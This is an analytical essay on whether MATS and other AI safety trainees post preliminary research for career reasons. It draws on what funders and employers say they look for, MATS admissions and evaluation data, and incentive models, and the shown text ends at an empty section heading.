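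The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) openly favors people with a track record of valuable work, particularly in the area of their application. Newcomers can still get money if they have "other signals" that they may do great work. According to ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, one fund manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Others can add scores, and the application succeeds if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3.

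Under this rule, an application that three managers each score at +2 fails, while one that two managers score at +5 and a third scores at 0 passes. The fund intends this, because it is willing to back even projects that will probably fail, as long as success would be valuable enough. A striking early result could therefore help an applicant more than a solid but unexciting one. Whether this rewards exaggeration depends on how well the first manager investigates, and the fund says it wants to avoid supporting people who might commit academic fraud.

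The Long-Term Future Fund, which once paid for many MATS extensions, no longer exists. EA Funds, which managed it, announced the closure in August 2026. The fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. Its replacement, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, started with about $1 million and hoped to raise significantly more. The new fund supports individuals and researcher training, usually with $10,000 to $150,000, but its launch announcement concentrated on helping people start organizations and didn't explain how the fund would judge an individual's ability. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF*, the outgoing managers said that some of them would continue making grants part-time, including through the ARM Fund, so part of the old fund's judgment may carry over.

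### Why references keep coming up

Even funders who read an applicant's work often want to hear from someone who knows the applicant. Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) describes an application form that includes a request for references, for grants open to both individuals and organizations. Tom Barnes listed failing to provide references as a common mistake in applications to EA Funds. Grantmakers there often contacted references, and could find it difficult to verify an applicant's claims without a third party. Asking for references is sensible because a public post usually can't show who had the idea or how much help that person got.

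FAR.AI, a safety research organization, says on its *Grantmaking* page that it can consider only researchers nominated by experts, because it has limited capacity to evaluate applications. It plans to open public calls later. Until then, an unknown trainee's posts can lead to a grant only if an expert notices them and nominates the trainee.

A former MATS trainee can usually name a mentor as a reference, so a post is likely to help them most with funders who also ask to see work. Padding the application is unlikely to help. Barnes much preferred that applicants with no track record in a field say so directly rather than fill the page with irrelevant information.

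## What do AI labs, safety organizations and PhD programs look for?

In a 2025 survey, employers in AI safety told applicants to publish their work. In a set of interviews from the same year, employers said they are most convinced to hire someone when they have worked with that person or heard good things from a colleague they trust.

The careers organization 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run organizations working on making advanced AI go well (*Survey results*, 2025). Respondents strongly emphasized working in public, which could mean projects, blog posts, forum comments, videos or small tools built with AI. Their reasoning is close to Spence's. Employers need to know that an applicant can do the work and is "proactive, energetic, and reasonable", and public work is one of the best ways to show this.

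80,000 Hours reported the results in a newsletter for job hunters and didn't say how many of the 38 gave this advice. The survey also covered much more than technical research. These organizations had the most trouble hiring chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI, and most trainees are preparing for a different kind of job.

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. Because there were so few senior researchers to supervise new people, organizations felt they had to avoid hiring mistakes. They therefore relied most on having worked with the candidate or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. Either one gave them much richer evidence than credentials, job interviews or even publications.

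Teichman describes the result as a synthesis of impressions and gives no counts. MATS chose the organizations and benefits from the conclusion that fellowships are crucial for hiring, since it runs one and asked for donations in the same post. But Teichman also reported a finding less favorable to MATS. Organizations said that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. So even a mentor's reference leaves employers unsure whether a candidate can work independently, which is what they most want to know.

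The two studies mostly don't conflict, because the best advice for applicants need not match the evidence employers value most. A leader who cares most about endorsements could still sensibly tell a stranger to publish, since applicants can decide to publish something this month but can't decide to have a respected researcher vouch for them. For technical jobs, though, the interviews suggest that an endorsement counts for more than a published paper, so it presumably counts for more than an unfinished forum post too.

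### Getting noticed

A post probably helps most when an employer has a great many applications and very little time to read them. 80,000 Hours' *How to become a better applicant in one week* is by a staff member who has worked on seven hiring rounds for 80,000 Hours and two other organizations. Just under 800 people applied in the most recent round. The writer split the applications with a colleague, spent less than five minutes on each and had to reject over 90% before the work tests.

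Most of the people this recruiter rejected had made no particular mistake, but nothing in their application stood out. The recruiter most often said yes because of a strong referral, ideally from someone they or a colleague knew, or because of something clear and memorable, such as relevant experience, an interesting project or a sharp answer. When undecided, the recruiter searched for the applicant online. The best outcome for an applicant was that a project or post made the recruiter want to meet them.

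The writer was hiring editors and writers for at least some of the roles, so good writing may have mattered more than it would for a research job. But any recruiter who has only five minutes per candidate will struggle to check an experiment, so an interesting post can help its author at this stage even if the result later turns out to be wrong.

References help people get hired, and this recruiter also put referrals first when deciding whom to notice. A post therefore looks more like a substitute for people who don't have a referral. Someone applying to MATS from outside the field may badly need a post. As with grants, a post should add less for trainees finishing MATS, who can usually name a mentor, unless the mentor is little known or unenthusiastic.

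A blog post has helped at least one person get a technical job. A research lead at Timaeus, a small AI safety organization, later learned that one of their posts had been "fairly influential" in the decision to hire them. Their essay, *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, advises newcomers to find an open problem that looks like a weekend's work, write up the results, put the code online and use this to apply for fellowships, grants and jobs. Each small project then helps win a slightly larger opportunity.

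This comes close to advising people to write preliminary posts to help their careers. The advice comes from one person hired by one small organization, who already had a PhD in mathematics and a couple of years' experience as a software engineer. The author also suggests choosing a problem that matches an organization's interests and emailing the results to its researchers, which would work just as well with an unpublished document.

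In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda described writing a blog post every day for a month to overcome perfectionism. Those posts helped start Nanda's field, mechanistic interpretability. Nanda attributes this success mostly to luck, and partly to creating many chances for it. People whose daily posts didn't succeed are unlikely to be interviewed about them on a podcast, so this example shows that quick writing can succeed, but not how often it does.

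Applicants may also post whatever work they have because they can't tell what employers want. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with organization leaders and people who recruit or match talent. One person who matches talent described a request to screen candidates for taste, judgment and "unique online presence", with no shared definition of any of them. A candidate had heard that they should show initiative by building something, but nobody could tell them what kind of project would count.

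### Being chosen

Applicants who pass the first screen usually have to take a work test, which shows the employer how they perform alone on a task like the job itself. According to 80,000 Hours' *High-impact roles hire differently*, nearly all the organizations it recommends use these tests, which can take many hours, and some use trials lasting several days. One organization interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* found that candidates with impressive résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background excelled.

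A showy post could even hurt its author at this stage. The 80,000 Hours recruiter describes many of these employers as "borderline maniacal about honesty and calibration" and advises candidates to admit mistakes and uncertainty. An interviewer who has read an overconfident post can ask about it. But that risk won't discourage exaggeration if the post already got its author past people who would otherwise have rejected them.

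The technical organizations in Teichman's interviews strongly preferred what MATS calls Iterators, people who can quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. Several posts in a few months could look like good evidence of that ability. Interviewees also wanted research taste, which they described as hard to find. Most technical organizations expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. A trainee who posts many small results might therefore be demonstrating a skill that employers expect to need less.

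### What the labs say

Of the three largest American labs, Anthropic most clearly encourages applicants to write posts. On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, the company tells applicants to put interesting independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source contributions at the top of their résumés. About half of its technical staff had no previous machine-learning experience, and about half have PhDs, so it has reason to look for evidence of ability beyond the usual credentials.

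Anthropic doesn't ask for unfinished work, and the word "thoughtful" suggests that a hasty post might not impress. But its rules give applicants a reason not to wait too long, because someone it rejects can reapply after 12 months, or sooner if their skills or experience change materially. A trainee who plans to apply in the fall may prefer an imperfect post by then to a careful paper the following spring.

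Anthropic's training program, the Fellows Program, is even less strict about credentials. Applicants don't need a PhD, machine-learning experience or published papers. The company says it cares more about how well they can carry out research. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic reviewed applications and checked references first, then used technical tests, interviews and a research discussion. It listed a record of open-source contributions among the things a strong candidate might have, but didn't list blog posts.

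The program is also an example of hiring people after working with them. Fellows spend four months on a project with mentors from Anthropic, and over 35% of past fellows have since joined the company full-time. According to its earlier job posting, over 40% had received a full-time offer. Both figures could be right if some people declined or later cohorts did slightly worse. Over 65% of all fellows have published work from the program. Anthropic's researchers will already know these projects, so fellows who hope to stay at the company have little need to post early to impress them, though those who want to work elsewhere have more reason to.

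Google DeepMind's safety team puts less emphasis on public work. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah ask for people who share the team's concern about extreme risks, take initiative and work well with others. They don't list publications or posts among the criteria. Applicants send a résumé, and the team strongly encourages them to add two paragraphs on why they would fit and why they want the job. The next step is a short screening interview, and a fairly small number of candidates go on to about four more interviews. Applicants can use AI coding agents without limit in the engineering interviews, and Farquhar and Shah expect most people who don't use them to fail.

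A post could still help there. Farquhar and Shah find it hard to tell from a résumé whether someone shares the team's concerns, and a post about AI risk might show that. The two paragraphs might also show it, and they take much less time. In its 2025 hiring round, Google DeepMind accepted research scientists without PhDs if they could demonstrate comparable research skill, and a strong write-up is one obvious way to do that. DeepMind didn't expect applicants to have read hundreds of posts and papers on alignment.

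The team also gets to know junior researchers by supervising them. Over the previous year, around 10 of its members had supervised roughly 50 people outside the company, which led to about 25 papers. Some of those people presumably apply for jobs later, competing with applicants whose posts may be excellent but whom nobody on the team has seen do research.

OpenAI says it values research ability, technical judgment and execution over specific credentials in applicants to its Safety Fellowship, and it requires contacts for references. As at Anthropic, dropping the demand for credentials doesn't mean relying on public writing, because reference checks and tests can provide much of the same evidence of ability.

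### References in the MATS data

Employers may not select for the qualities they say they value, and the qualities they select for may not predict good research. MATS's data allow a partial check of both possibilities, but only for admission to a training program. The data come from the unsigned collection of analyses dated May 2026. Its written summaries sometimes contradict its tables, so the figures here are from the tables.

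MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compares summer 2026 applicants by who their referees were, counting an applicant as successful if at least one mentor ranked them. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* examines whether mentors in the winter 2026 cohort gave better ratings, on a scale of roughly 1 to 10, to trainees with particular types of referee.

| Referee's background | Success rate with this referee | Success rate without | Difference in mentor's rating |
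|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organization | 19.6% (250 people) | 7.2% | +0.33 (32 people) |
| Government or policy | 12.2% (147) | 8.3% | −0.15 (5) |
| University, AI or machine learning | 11.3% (772) | 7.1% | −0.49 (40) |
| AI industry | 10.2% (324) | 8.3% | −0.33 (21) |
| Other industry | 4.4% (296) | 9.2% | −0.31 (5) |

Applicants with a reference from an AI safety organization were nearly three times as likely to succeed as those without one. Much of this gap is probably because those with a reference had already worked in the field. Among empirical-track applicants who reached the mentors' stage, having such a reference predicted success only slightly better than chance, with a score of 0.57 where chance is 0.5.

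Trainees with these references also got slightly higher ratings from their mentors. But once MATS took into account the scores human reviewers had already given their applications, the references did not help predict the ratings. The lower ratings of people with academic referees fit a complaint in Teichman's interviews that "every professor says their students are brilliant", but with 40 people in one cohort, they could easily be a coincidence.

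These figures provide little evidence about the references that employers say they rely on. MATS recorded where each referee worked, but the analyses didn't test what the referee wrote or how well they knew the applicant, so a detailed warning from a safety researcher would count the same as high praise. Applicants with a contact in the field were selected more often, but the results don't show whether a good mentor's honest opinion predicts performance.

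### Publication records and mentors' ratings

For the summer 2025 and winter 2026 cohorts, reviewers scored applicants on research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. The overview of the MATS collection calls publication record the most consistent signal across cohorts and recommends continuing to score it.

The best support for this comes from MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, which found that publication record contributed more than any other part of the application to predicting who would publish after the program, in both cohorts where reviewers scored it. This isn't surprising, since people who have published before know how to do it again, and it doesn't show that they do better research. It isn't clear whether reviewers gave any credit for forum posts, so the finding supports having a track record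 more than posting an unfinished result.

The evidence is weaker for mentors' ratings. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found no feature that was a strong predictor in all three cohorts studied. Taken together, the features explained 8% of the variation in ratings for winter 2024–25, 34% for summer 2025 and 26% for winter 2026. (The accompanying text puts all three below 25%, which is wrong for the last two.)

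Even these percentages are too high. MATS fitted each model to between 55 and 67 trainees and measured how well it described the same people. If p features have nothing to do with the ratings of n people, a regression will still explain p/(n − 1) of the variation on average, by chance. The winter 2024–25 model had 57 trainees and three to five features, depending on how MATS coded them. Useless features would have explained 5% to 9% on average, so a result of 8% is no evidence that the application predicted anything.

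The two later models had seven to nine features. With that many, chance alone would explain about 11% to 14% of the variation for summer 2025 and 13% to 17% for winter 2026. The models explained 34% and 26%, so the later applications probably contained some information about how trainees would perform, though not enough to account for the full 34% and 26%.

Most of that information may have come from the human reviewers. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, the reviewers' four scores explained 16% of the variation for summer 2025 and 18% for winter 2026, compared with about 5% and 7% expected by chance. MATS also had a language model sort each applicant's skills by level of experience. The number of skills at each level explained only 5% and 6%, hardly more than chance. This was a crude version of the automated scoring that MATS used for summer 2026, so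 it isn't a fair test of the full system. But it suggests that reviewers learn more from judging an applicant's research than from counting résumé entries.

In the same collection, applicants' scores on CodeSignal, an online coding test, predicted admission fairly well in three cohorts, at 0.70 to 0.78 on the scale where 0.5 is chance. But the scores had almost no relationship with how mentors later rated the people admitted. Selection may again explain part of this, since most people with low scores weren't admitted. Still, a program can keep selecting people for something that doesn't distinguish its better trainees from its worse ones. The same could be true of posts, which these analyses didn't test separately.

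### What alumni credit

In the 2025 MATS survey, the most common answer alumni gave about what had helped them was skill, narrowly ahead of a stronger résumé. 24 people named professional connections, and 13 named one-on-one support from MATS staff. According to the accompanying text, alumni named skill less often than connections and credentials. That is right only if you add the résumé, connections and reference answers together, and some of those 75 mentions may come from the same people.

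None of the answers listed was public writing. A post could have helped by strengthening someone's résumé or attracting a useful contact, so the survey doesn't show that posts were unimportant. Alumni may also not know why an employer chose them. The author at Timaeus only learned later that their blog post had been influential.

### PhD programs

PhD programs probably give less weight to forum posts than AI safety employers do. Applicants in computer science typically submit transcripts, a statement of purpose, a résumé and about three letters of recommendation. They can mention a post in the statement or on the résumé, but no part of the application is meant for posts. A conference paper probably carries more weight because it has passed peer review. A workshop paper usually gets a lighter review and can report work at an earlier stage, so it is a realistic goal for a trainee with a few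 months of results. These comparisons are inferences from how applications work, and there may be plenty of exceptions. A professor who reads the Alignment Forum could well be more impressed by a good post there than by a workshop paper on an unrelated topic.

Recommendation letters are likely to matter more for trainees. Admissions committees, like employers, have to judge applicants they haven't worked with, and a mentor can describe months of work that hasn't produced a paper yet. Many American PhD programs have December deadlines, so a trainee who finishes a summer program may have only a few months to produce something to show. That is a reason to post early, but a mentor's letter can describe the unfinished project without making it public.

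Committees may not be very good at predicting who will succeed. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied students in MD-PhD programs, which combine medical and research training. None of the applicant information they examined, alone or in combination, predicted performance in the program or later research effort, even when they compared only the top and bottom fifths of students. But these students had all already been admitted, and medicine is very different from machine learning, so the result is only a loose guide to how well an alignment trainee's application would predict their research.

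## Is career benefit the main reason trainees post early?

There is good evidence that trainees worry about their careers, but much less evidence that this worry makes them post early. At the end of MATS's winter 2023–24 program, over 60% of trainees named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety, more than named any other obstacle. The share had been 75% at the end of the previous summer's program. Funding was the second most common obstacle, and more trainees worried about it when they left than when they arrived. One trainee's remaining obstacle was "getting past the resume screen in research labs".

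Trainees still worried about their job prospects after more time in the program. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports on a survey that 16 trainees answered near the end of their extension. At least 60% worried about whether they had enough technical experience for the jobs they wanted, and at least 60% worried about how few jobs there were.

But a trainee who feels short of publications doesn't necessarily post early. Many were presumably thinking of conference papers, and someone who wants one may hold results back until it is ready. The number of trainees worried about their publication record rose during the summer program but fell during the winter one. MATS took this to mean that the winter trainees had worked more deliberately on one publishable project instead of repeatedly changing direction. If so, the pressure to publish led some of them to work more patiently.

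The trainee who described MATS in 2026 also thought that posts and applications could wait. They had arrived with no PhD, no formal research experience and no first-author paper at a leading conference, so they needed proof of ability as much as anyone. They advised people in the same position to spend the main phase on the project, earn a good reference from the mentor, and leave job applications for the extension. A trainee following that plan would post during the main phase only if it helped the project or the mentor wanted it. The 2026 trainee also found that being a MATS fellow led to opportunities in itself, which makes a post less necessary.

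Few trainees say why they posted. One exception is a July 2025 post about humanity losing power to AI, on LessWrong's list of posts connected with MATS, which has "MATS project summary for feedback" in its title. In the 2026 account, the writer explains that they couldn't find a recent description of the program, so they wrote the one they wished they'd had, without polishing it much. An early-career researcher on the Effective Altruism Forum asked someone who reviews applications how people like them could get quick comments on research ideas, and how rough independent work could be before it hurt an application.

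These statements are weak evidence, because someone who posts to impress a hiring team is unlikely to say so in the title and may sincerely believe they are posting for comments.

### Other reasons to post early

Trainees could have at least six other reasons to post unfinished work. Each should produce somewhat different patterns in who posts, when they post and what they write. The patterns in this table are inferences, and nobody has measured them.

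| Reason for posting | When | What | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career benefit | Shortly before applications and decisions | Work that a stranger can judge quickly | People looking for a position, under names evaluators will recognize |
| Feedback | While the authors can still change the project | Specific questions and open doubts | People with few expert colleagues, employed or not |
| Learning by writing | Soon after starting on a topic | Notes and explanations of other people's work | Newcomers to the topic, including those with secure jobs |
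| Program requirements and mentors' habits | In bursts around program dates | Similar posts from the same group | Most trainees of some mentors and few of others |
| Belief that powerful AI is close | As soon as others could use the result | Short reports with little polish | People who expect powerful AI soonest |
| Forum status | While a topic is getting attention | Posts written for the forum's regulars | Active users, who keep posting after they find a job |
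| Duty to share | When others might repeat the work | Failed attempts, data and code | Anyone, even anonymously |

**Feedback.** An early comment can save months of work on a bad idea. But MATS trainees can already get good criticism privately from their mentors, and they can often reach a paper's authors on the program's internal chat, as the 2026 trainee found. Public comments should matter more to people outside such a program. Posts also don't reliably get comments. The July 2025 post that asked for feedback got six, and plenty of posts on LessWrong's list got none.

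Feedback can be much more valuable when it arrives before a conference deadline. In 2024, the deadline for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, was 22 May, and according to the extension retrospective, such deadlines shaped how trainees planned their work. "Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction", one of the more popular posts on LessWrong's list, went up on 27 April and drew 96 comments. Anyone preparing a NeurIPS paper could still have used comments that arrived then. The spring extension had started on 1 April, so wanting to get into it can hardly explain the date, though a later job search might.

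*Notes on How do we become confident in the safety of a* contains a LessWrong user's self-described "low-effort" notes on an essay by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. The user hoped that publishing would force them to take better notes and would help other readers. Because they were writing for readers, they followed the essay's structure more closely and went on fewer tangents, which they thought probably wasn't ideal for them. It isn't clear that this person was ever a trainee. Still, learning explains such a post better than career benefit does, because a summary that its author calls low-effort is unlikely to impress an employer.

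A deadline probably caused one burst of posts in MATS's early days. LessWrong's list of MATS posts has at least seven, by six authors, dated 18 or 19 July 2022 in UTC. In California time, two went up at about ten past midnight, and another two, both by one author, went up minutes before the following midnight. That looks like people finishing an assignment, although the list doesn't confirm this. One title includes "for SERI MATS", the program's name at the time, and at least two of the posts explain someone else's ideas.

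An assignment can also be part of an application. MATS began with a work trial in which Hubinger mentored all the participants. In its final phase, each participant chose an earlier piece of research, usually an Alignment Forum post, from Hubinger's selection, and wrote a piece explaining and expanding on it. If the program used the results to decide who could stay, nobody could tell from the posting dates whether participants posted to complete the assignment or to keep their place.

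Assignments explain less of the early posting by recent cohorts. MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) asked summer trainees for two to five pages about their project, but they submitted the plan through a form rather than posting it publicly. Mentors may still expect public posts. Vanessa Kosoy, who mentored in winter 2023–24, counted "multiple valuable alignment forum posts" among the benefits of mentoring. A trainee may also post because everyone else in the group does.

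**Short timelines.** Many people in AI safety expect AI to match or exceed human abilities within a few years, so conferences seem very slow to them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Results about a particular model can also lose much of their value when the next model comes out.

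Urgency can also discourage posting. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone expecting such AI within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." Urgency is therefore a good reason to choose a forum over a conference, but it explains writing at all only if the author thinks others will use the result soon. The 2026 trainee did find urgency motivating. They believed AI would turn out badly by default, and they thought neither money nor promotions drove the hardest workers around them, especially the mentors from Anthropic. One reader suspected these people might simply like research more than anything else.

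People can enjoy being well known on LessWrong whether or not it gets them a job. The Alignment Forum offers a more formal reward, which is membership. Transformer reports that working on alignment professionally isn't enough to join, and that new members must first earn the trust of existing ones, which they can do by posting a lot of excellent alignment work on LessWrong. A trainee who wanted membership would have to post publicly, while one who only wanted a job could email a draft to the hiring team.

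Status and career benefit are hard to separate, because some evaluators read the forum. One LessWrong commenter wrote that people could gain a lot of status in AI safety by publishing quickly and claiming large contributions. But the commenter also thought that most people in the field consider the problem too important to publish just for their careers if doing so drew attention away from more promising research. The commenter offered no data for either claim.

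**Duty to share.** The 2026 trainee learned over dinner that other people were already pursuing two of their ideas, and avoided what they considered two dead ends. Researchers who live far from Berkeley or London miss such conversations, so an early post could save them weeks. That is a good reason to post, but it doesn't show how many trainees post for that reason. An author who cared mainly about saving others' time should be as willing to report a failed idea as a successful one.

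### Are early results undersupplied?

The worry about career incentives assumes that trainees post too much unfinished work, or post it too soon. An alignment researcher argued on LessWrong that there is too little such work. Governments often fund basic research because private companies can't capture most of the benefit, and the researcher argued that academia similarly produces too few rough ideas, early results and new ways of looking at a problem because they are hard to turn into prestige. The researcher thought that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had done well at encouraging such work but that the field still needed more. They wanted MATS to become slightly more like Inkhaven, a residency whose participants publish a blog post every day, and less like a startup incubator or a machine-learning bootcamp.

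If early results bring so little prestige, career benefit is a poor explanation for posting them. This argument is fairly convincing for trainees who want a PhD place, but less so for those who want a job in AI safety, where employers advise applicants to work in public. Posting on forums can also earn trainees prestige that they wouldn't get in academia. The same researcher, who ran a reading group on AI safety for graduate students, considered making LessWrong posts a core part of it and measuring success by the points they earned. Students in such a group would soon have a reason to post that had little to do with sharing early results.

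In a 2023 LessWrong post that Transformer describes, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recounted urging alignment researchers outside universities to publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. They answered that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Krueger concluded that the problem was incentives, and that funders might have to make money conditional on legible output.

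One commenter objected that funders can get people to do almost anything by paying only for that, so funders should first be sure the work they pay for is better than what people would otherwise do. The commenter said thousands of academics already had to produce legible work to keep their funding, and it wasn't obvious what a dozen more would add. Another commenter replied that nobody was paying those academics to produce the right kind of work.

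A full-time alignment researcher who had written no peer-reviewed papers about alignment in two years raised the most detailed objection. They thought that for some projects, getting results into a conference would cut useful research in half or worse, especially if it changed which problems people chose. They also pointed out that academics already complain about colleagues who exaggerate their originality, chase fashionable topics and split one result into several papers. Their posts and direct conversations had made far more neuroscientists familiar with their ideas than papers would have.

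A commenter who wrote for both journals and forums answered that this researcher was unusually good at reaching people. Clear publications mostly benefit people other than their authors, so authors who consider only their own interests will write too few of them. Early-career researchers without a PhD also find it hard to be taken seriously without a record that others can easily assess. The commenter recommended starting with preprints, which avoid the delays of peer review but bring less feedback.

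Both shortages could be real, since trainees might share too few rough results and also do too little to make the good ones usable by outsiders. A forum post takes less time than a careful paper and reaches people who already know the background, while most of the paper's benefit goes to strangers. Krueger's proposal would give trainees less reason to post before a paper was ready if funders accepted only papers, but more reason if funders accepted forum posts.

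Krueger also suggested, cynically, that researchers who don't publish protect themselves from competition, because anyone interested in the topic has to come to them. A commenter found it much more plausible that papers really aren't worth the time, or that researchers exaggerate the effort because writing papers is boring. The commenter thought the reasons researchers gave were their real ones. Krueger answered that motives are complex and that incentives can influence people without their noticing. Career incentives could influence trainees who say they post for feedback in the same way, so arguing about their sincerity won't settle why they post.

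### How to tell the motives apart

If trainees post to win extensions, posts should be more frequent before MATS decides than afterward. In summer 2024, for example, research plans were due on 19 July, and MATS warned that an outside grant manager might see them. A researcher could start by counting that cohort's posts in the weeks before and after the deadline.

Bunching of posts before a deadline would be weak evidence of career motives, because a shared deadline also pushes people to finish for other reasons. A better test would compare trainees who faced the same deadline but had different amounts at stake. In winter 2023–24, 42 trainees applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for money to continue, while five had arrived with grants they could already use for the extension. If career pressure drives early posting, the 42 should have posted sooner than the five, or posted less finished work.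 Five people are too few for a firm answer, but combining several cohorts might provide enough.

If trainees had been writing early posts for outside grantmakers, such posts should have become less common after MATS moved to fully funded extensions. But AI tools made research and writing much faster over the same period, which could easily hide a decline. Comparing MATS with a program that didn't change its rules would help separate the two effects.

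Another good test would be whether the same person posts less, or waits longer to post, after getting a secure job. Some people with secure jobs do post on forums, as Neel Nanda does while working at Google DeepMind, so job hunting can't be everyone's only reason for posting. But a drop in posting could also come from an employer's restrictions. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed the company's papers and blog posts before publication, and that this affected which projects people took on. It would be safer to study people who move to organizations with few restrictions, or to PhD programs with guaranteed funding.

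LessWrong's list includes research posts by people using pseudonyms such as MadHatter and carboniferous_umbraculum. This is slight evidence against career benefit as the main motive, because a pseudonym makes it harder for strangers at a lab to recognize someone's work. But applicants can still link to their posts on their résumés.

Programs could also ask trainees why they posted. The published results of MATS's late-2025 alumni survey don't cover this. A confidential question on the day of posting would be better than one asked years later, when trainees know whether the post got them a job. Programs might ask what trainees would have done if no evaluator could ever see the post. Some would still not be fully honest, so the answers would be most useful alongside the dates.

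Nobody seems to have published any of these tests, though much of the data exists. MATS has application records and mentor evaluations from several cohorts, and LessWrong timestamps every post. Someone would still have to match the posts to trainees and judge how finished each project was, preferably without knowing who was looking for a job at the time.

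## Does career pressure make trainees' research hastier or showier?

A trainee who posts early to get a job may still post good research. Career pressure does harm when it leads trainees to skip checks or oversell their results. How strong that temptation is depends on what happens to trainees who wait and to those who post mistakes.

### A decision in week 13

Here is an example with invented numbers. In week 13, an employer will choose whom to hire. In week 10, a trainee has an exciting result and can either post it now or spend two more months checking it. An early post has a 40% chance of containing a serious flaw. The checked version will have none, but it will come too late to count in the hiring decision unless a mentor vouches for the trainee before week 13, which would secure the job.

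Let the job be worth 1. Suppose employers catch only a quarter of flaws, and a trainee who is caught loses the job but nothing more. The chance of getting caught is the 0.4 chance of a flaw × 0.25, or 10%, so posting early is worth 0.9.

Now suppose employers catch three quarters of flaws, and getting caught also does the trainee harm equal to twice the job's value. The chance of getting caught rises to 30%. The trainee gets the job 70% of the time and loses twice its value the other 30%, so posting early is worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 times the job's value.

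The value of waiting equals the probability that the mentor vouches for the trainee. Waiting is better than posting early if that probability is above 90% with lenient employers, or above 10% with strict ones.

| Value of posting early | A caught flaw only loses the job | A caught flaw also costs twice the job |
|---|---|---|
| Employers catch a quarter of flaws | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Employers catch three quarters of flaws | 0.7 | 0.1 |

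A trainee with a 50% chance of a mentor's backing would post early in three of these four cases. The risk of making mistakes does little to discourage early posting unless employers often notice mistakes and penalize them harshly.

Strict employers wouldn't stop everyone from posting early. A trainee with an even chance of backing would still gain from an early post if it had less than about a 22% chance of being flawed. With the lenient employers, even a trainee who knows the post is wrong would gain, because three quarters of flaws go unnoticed.

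The example fits job applications to strangers better than the MATS extension. MATS requires the mentor's endorsement but not a post, and it accepts a large majority of extension applicants, so most of its trainees lose little by waiting to post. The example also leaves out the sensible option of posting early, saying what is still unchecked, and finishing the work later.

### Why rewards for output can lower quality

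The trainee in the example hurries because employers can see that a post exists more easily than whether it is right. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how people divide their time when an employer can measure only some of what they do.

One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and more on the narrow skills tested. Factories that pay workers per item have a similar problem. Workers may produce more items of lower quality if the factory can't easily judge quality, and even if it can, they may neglect the machines they share.

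In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer pays a fixed amount plus a bonus based on imperfect measures of the results. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly study the case where the worker finds effort equally taxing whichever task it goes to. A bigger bonus for one task then draws attention away from the others. The bonus for a measurable task should therefore be smaller when the other tasks are harder to measure, and sometimes a flat wage is best. They suggest this may be why a publication pays freelance writers by the word but gives its staff reporters a salary.

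A trainee's stipend is a flat wage in that it doesn't rise with the number of posts. The job at the end is more like a bonus. An employer can see a write-up, but not the time its author spent checking for a bug and finding none. If employers give credit only for posts, trainees have a reason to spend less time checking.

The comparison has limits. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer sets the worker's whole reward, while no single evaluator controls a trainee's prospects. A lab that ignores quick posts can't stop its competitors from rewarding them. Evaluators can also observe care to some extent, through work tests and mentors who have seen the trainee reject their own results.

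Higginson and Munafò (2016), in *Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions*, borrowed a method that biologists use to predict animal behavior. They asked what a scientist would do to get the most career benefit from a limited budget. The scientist chooses how to divide the budget between looking for new effects and confirming old ones, and how large to make each study of a new effect. The career value of the resulting publications is

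γN<sub>E</sub> + 1 − e<sup>−φ(N<sub>E</sub> + N<sub>C</sub>)</sup>

where N<sub>E</sub> is the number of published studies reporting new effects and N<sub>C</sub> the number of published confirmations. A larger γ means a larger bonus for novelty. A larger φ means that extra publications lose their value faster, as they do when a hiring committee looks only at someone's best few.

With values taken from the scientific literature, the scientist does best by spending most of the budget on many small studies of new effects. These studies have a statistical power of only 10% to 40%, which is the chance that a study will detect an effect if it is real. About half of the published conclusions are wrong.

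Low statistical power makes a larger share of positive results false. Suppose a field runs 1,000 studies with 20% power, and one idea in five is correct, one of the values Higginson and Munafò tried. The 200 studies of correct ideas produce 40 positive results. The other 800 also produce 40, because the usual statistical threshold lets through 5% of false ideas by chance. So half of the 80 positive results are false. With 80% power, there would be 160 true positives and 40 false ones, so only a fifth would be false. But higher power requires larger studies, which cost much more, so each scientist would have fewer new findings to publish.

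In the model, journals publish studies of new effects only when the results are statistically significant. LessWrong has no such rule, so a trainee can post a failed experiment there. But an employer who reads one post per applicant values extra posts very little (a large φ) and is probably more impressed by a discovery than by a failure. Trainees who expect this have a reason to try many small ideas and write up the one that seemed to work. The formula doesn't include the harm to other people who rely on the result.

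### Racing to be first

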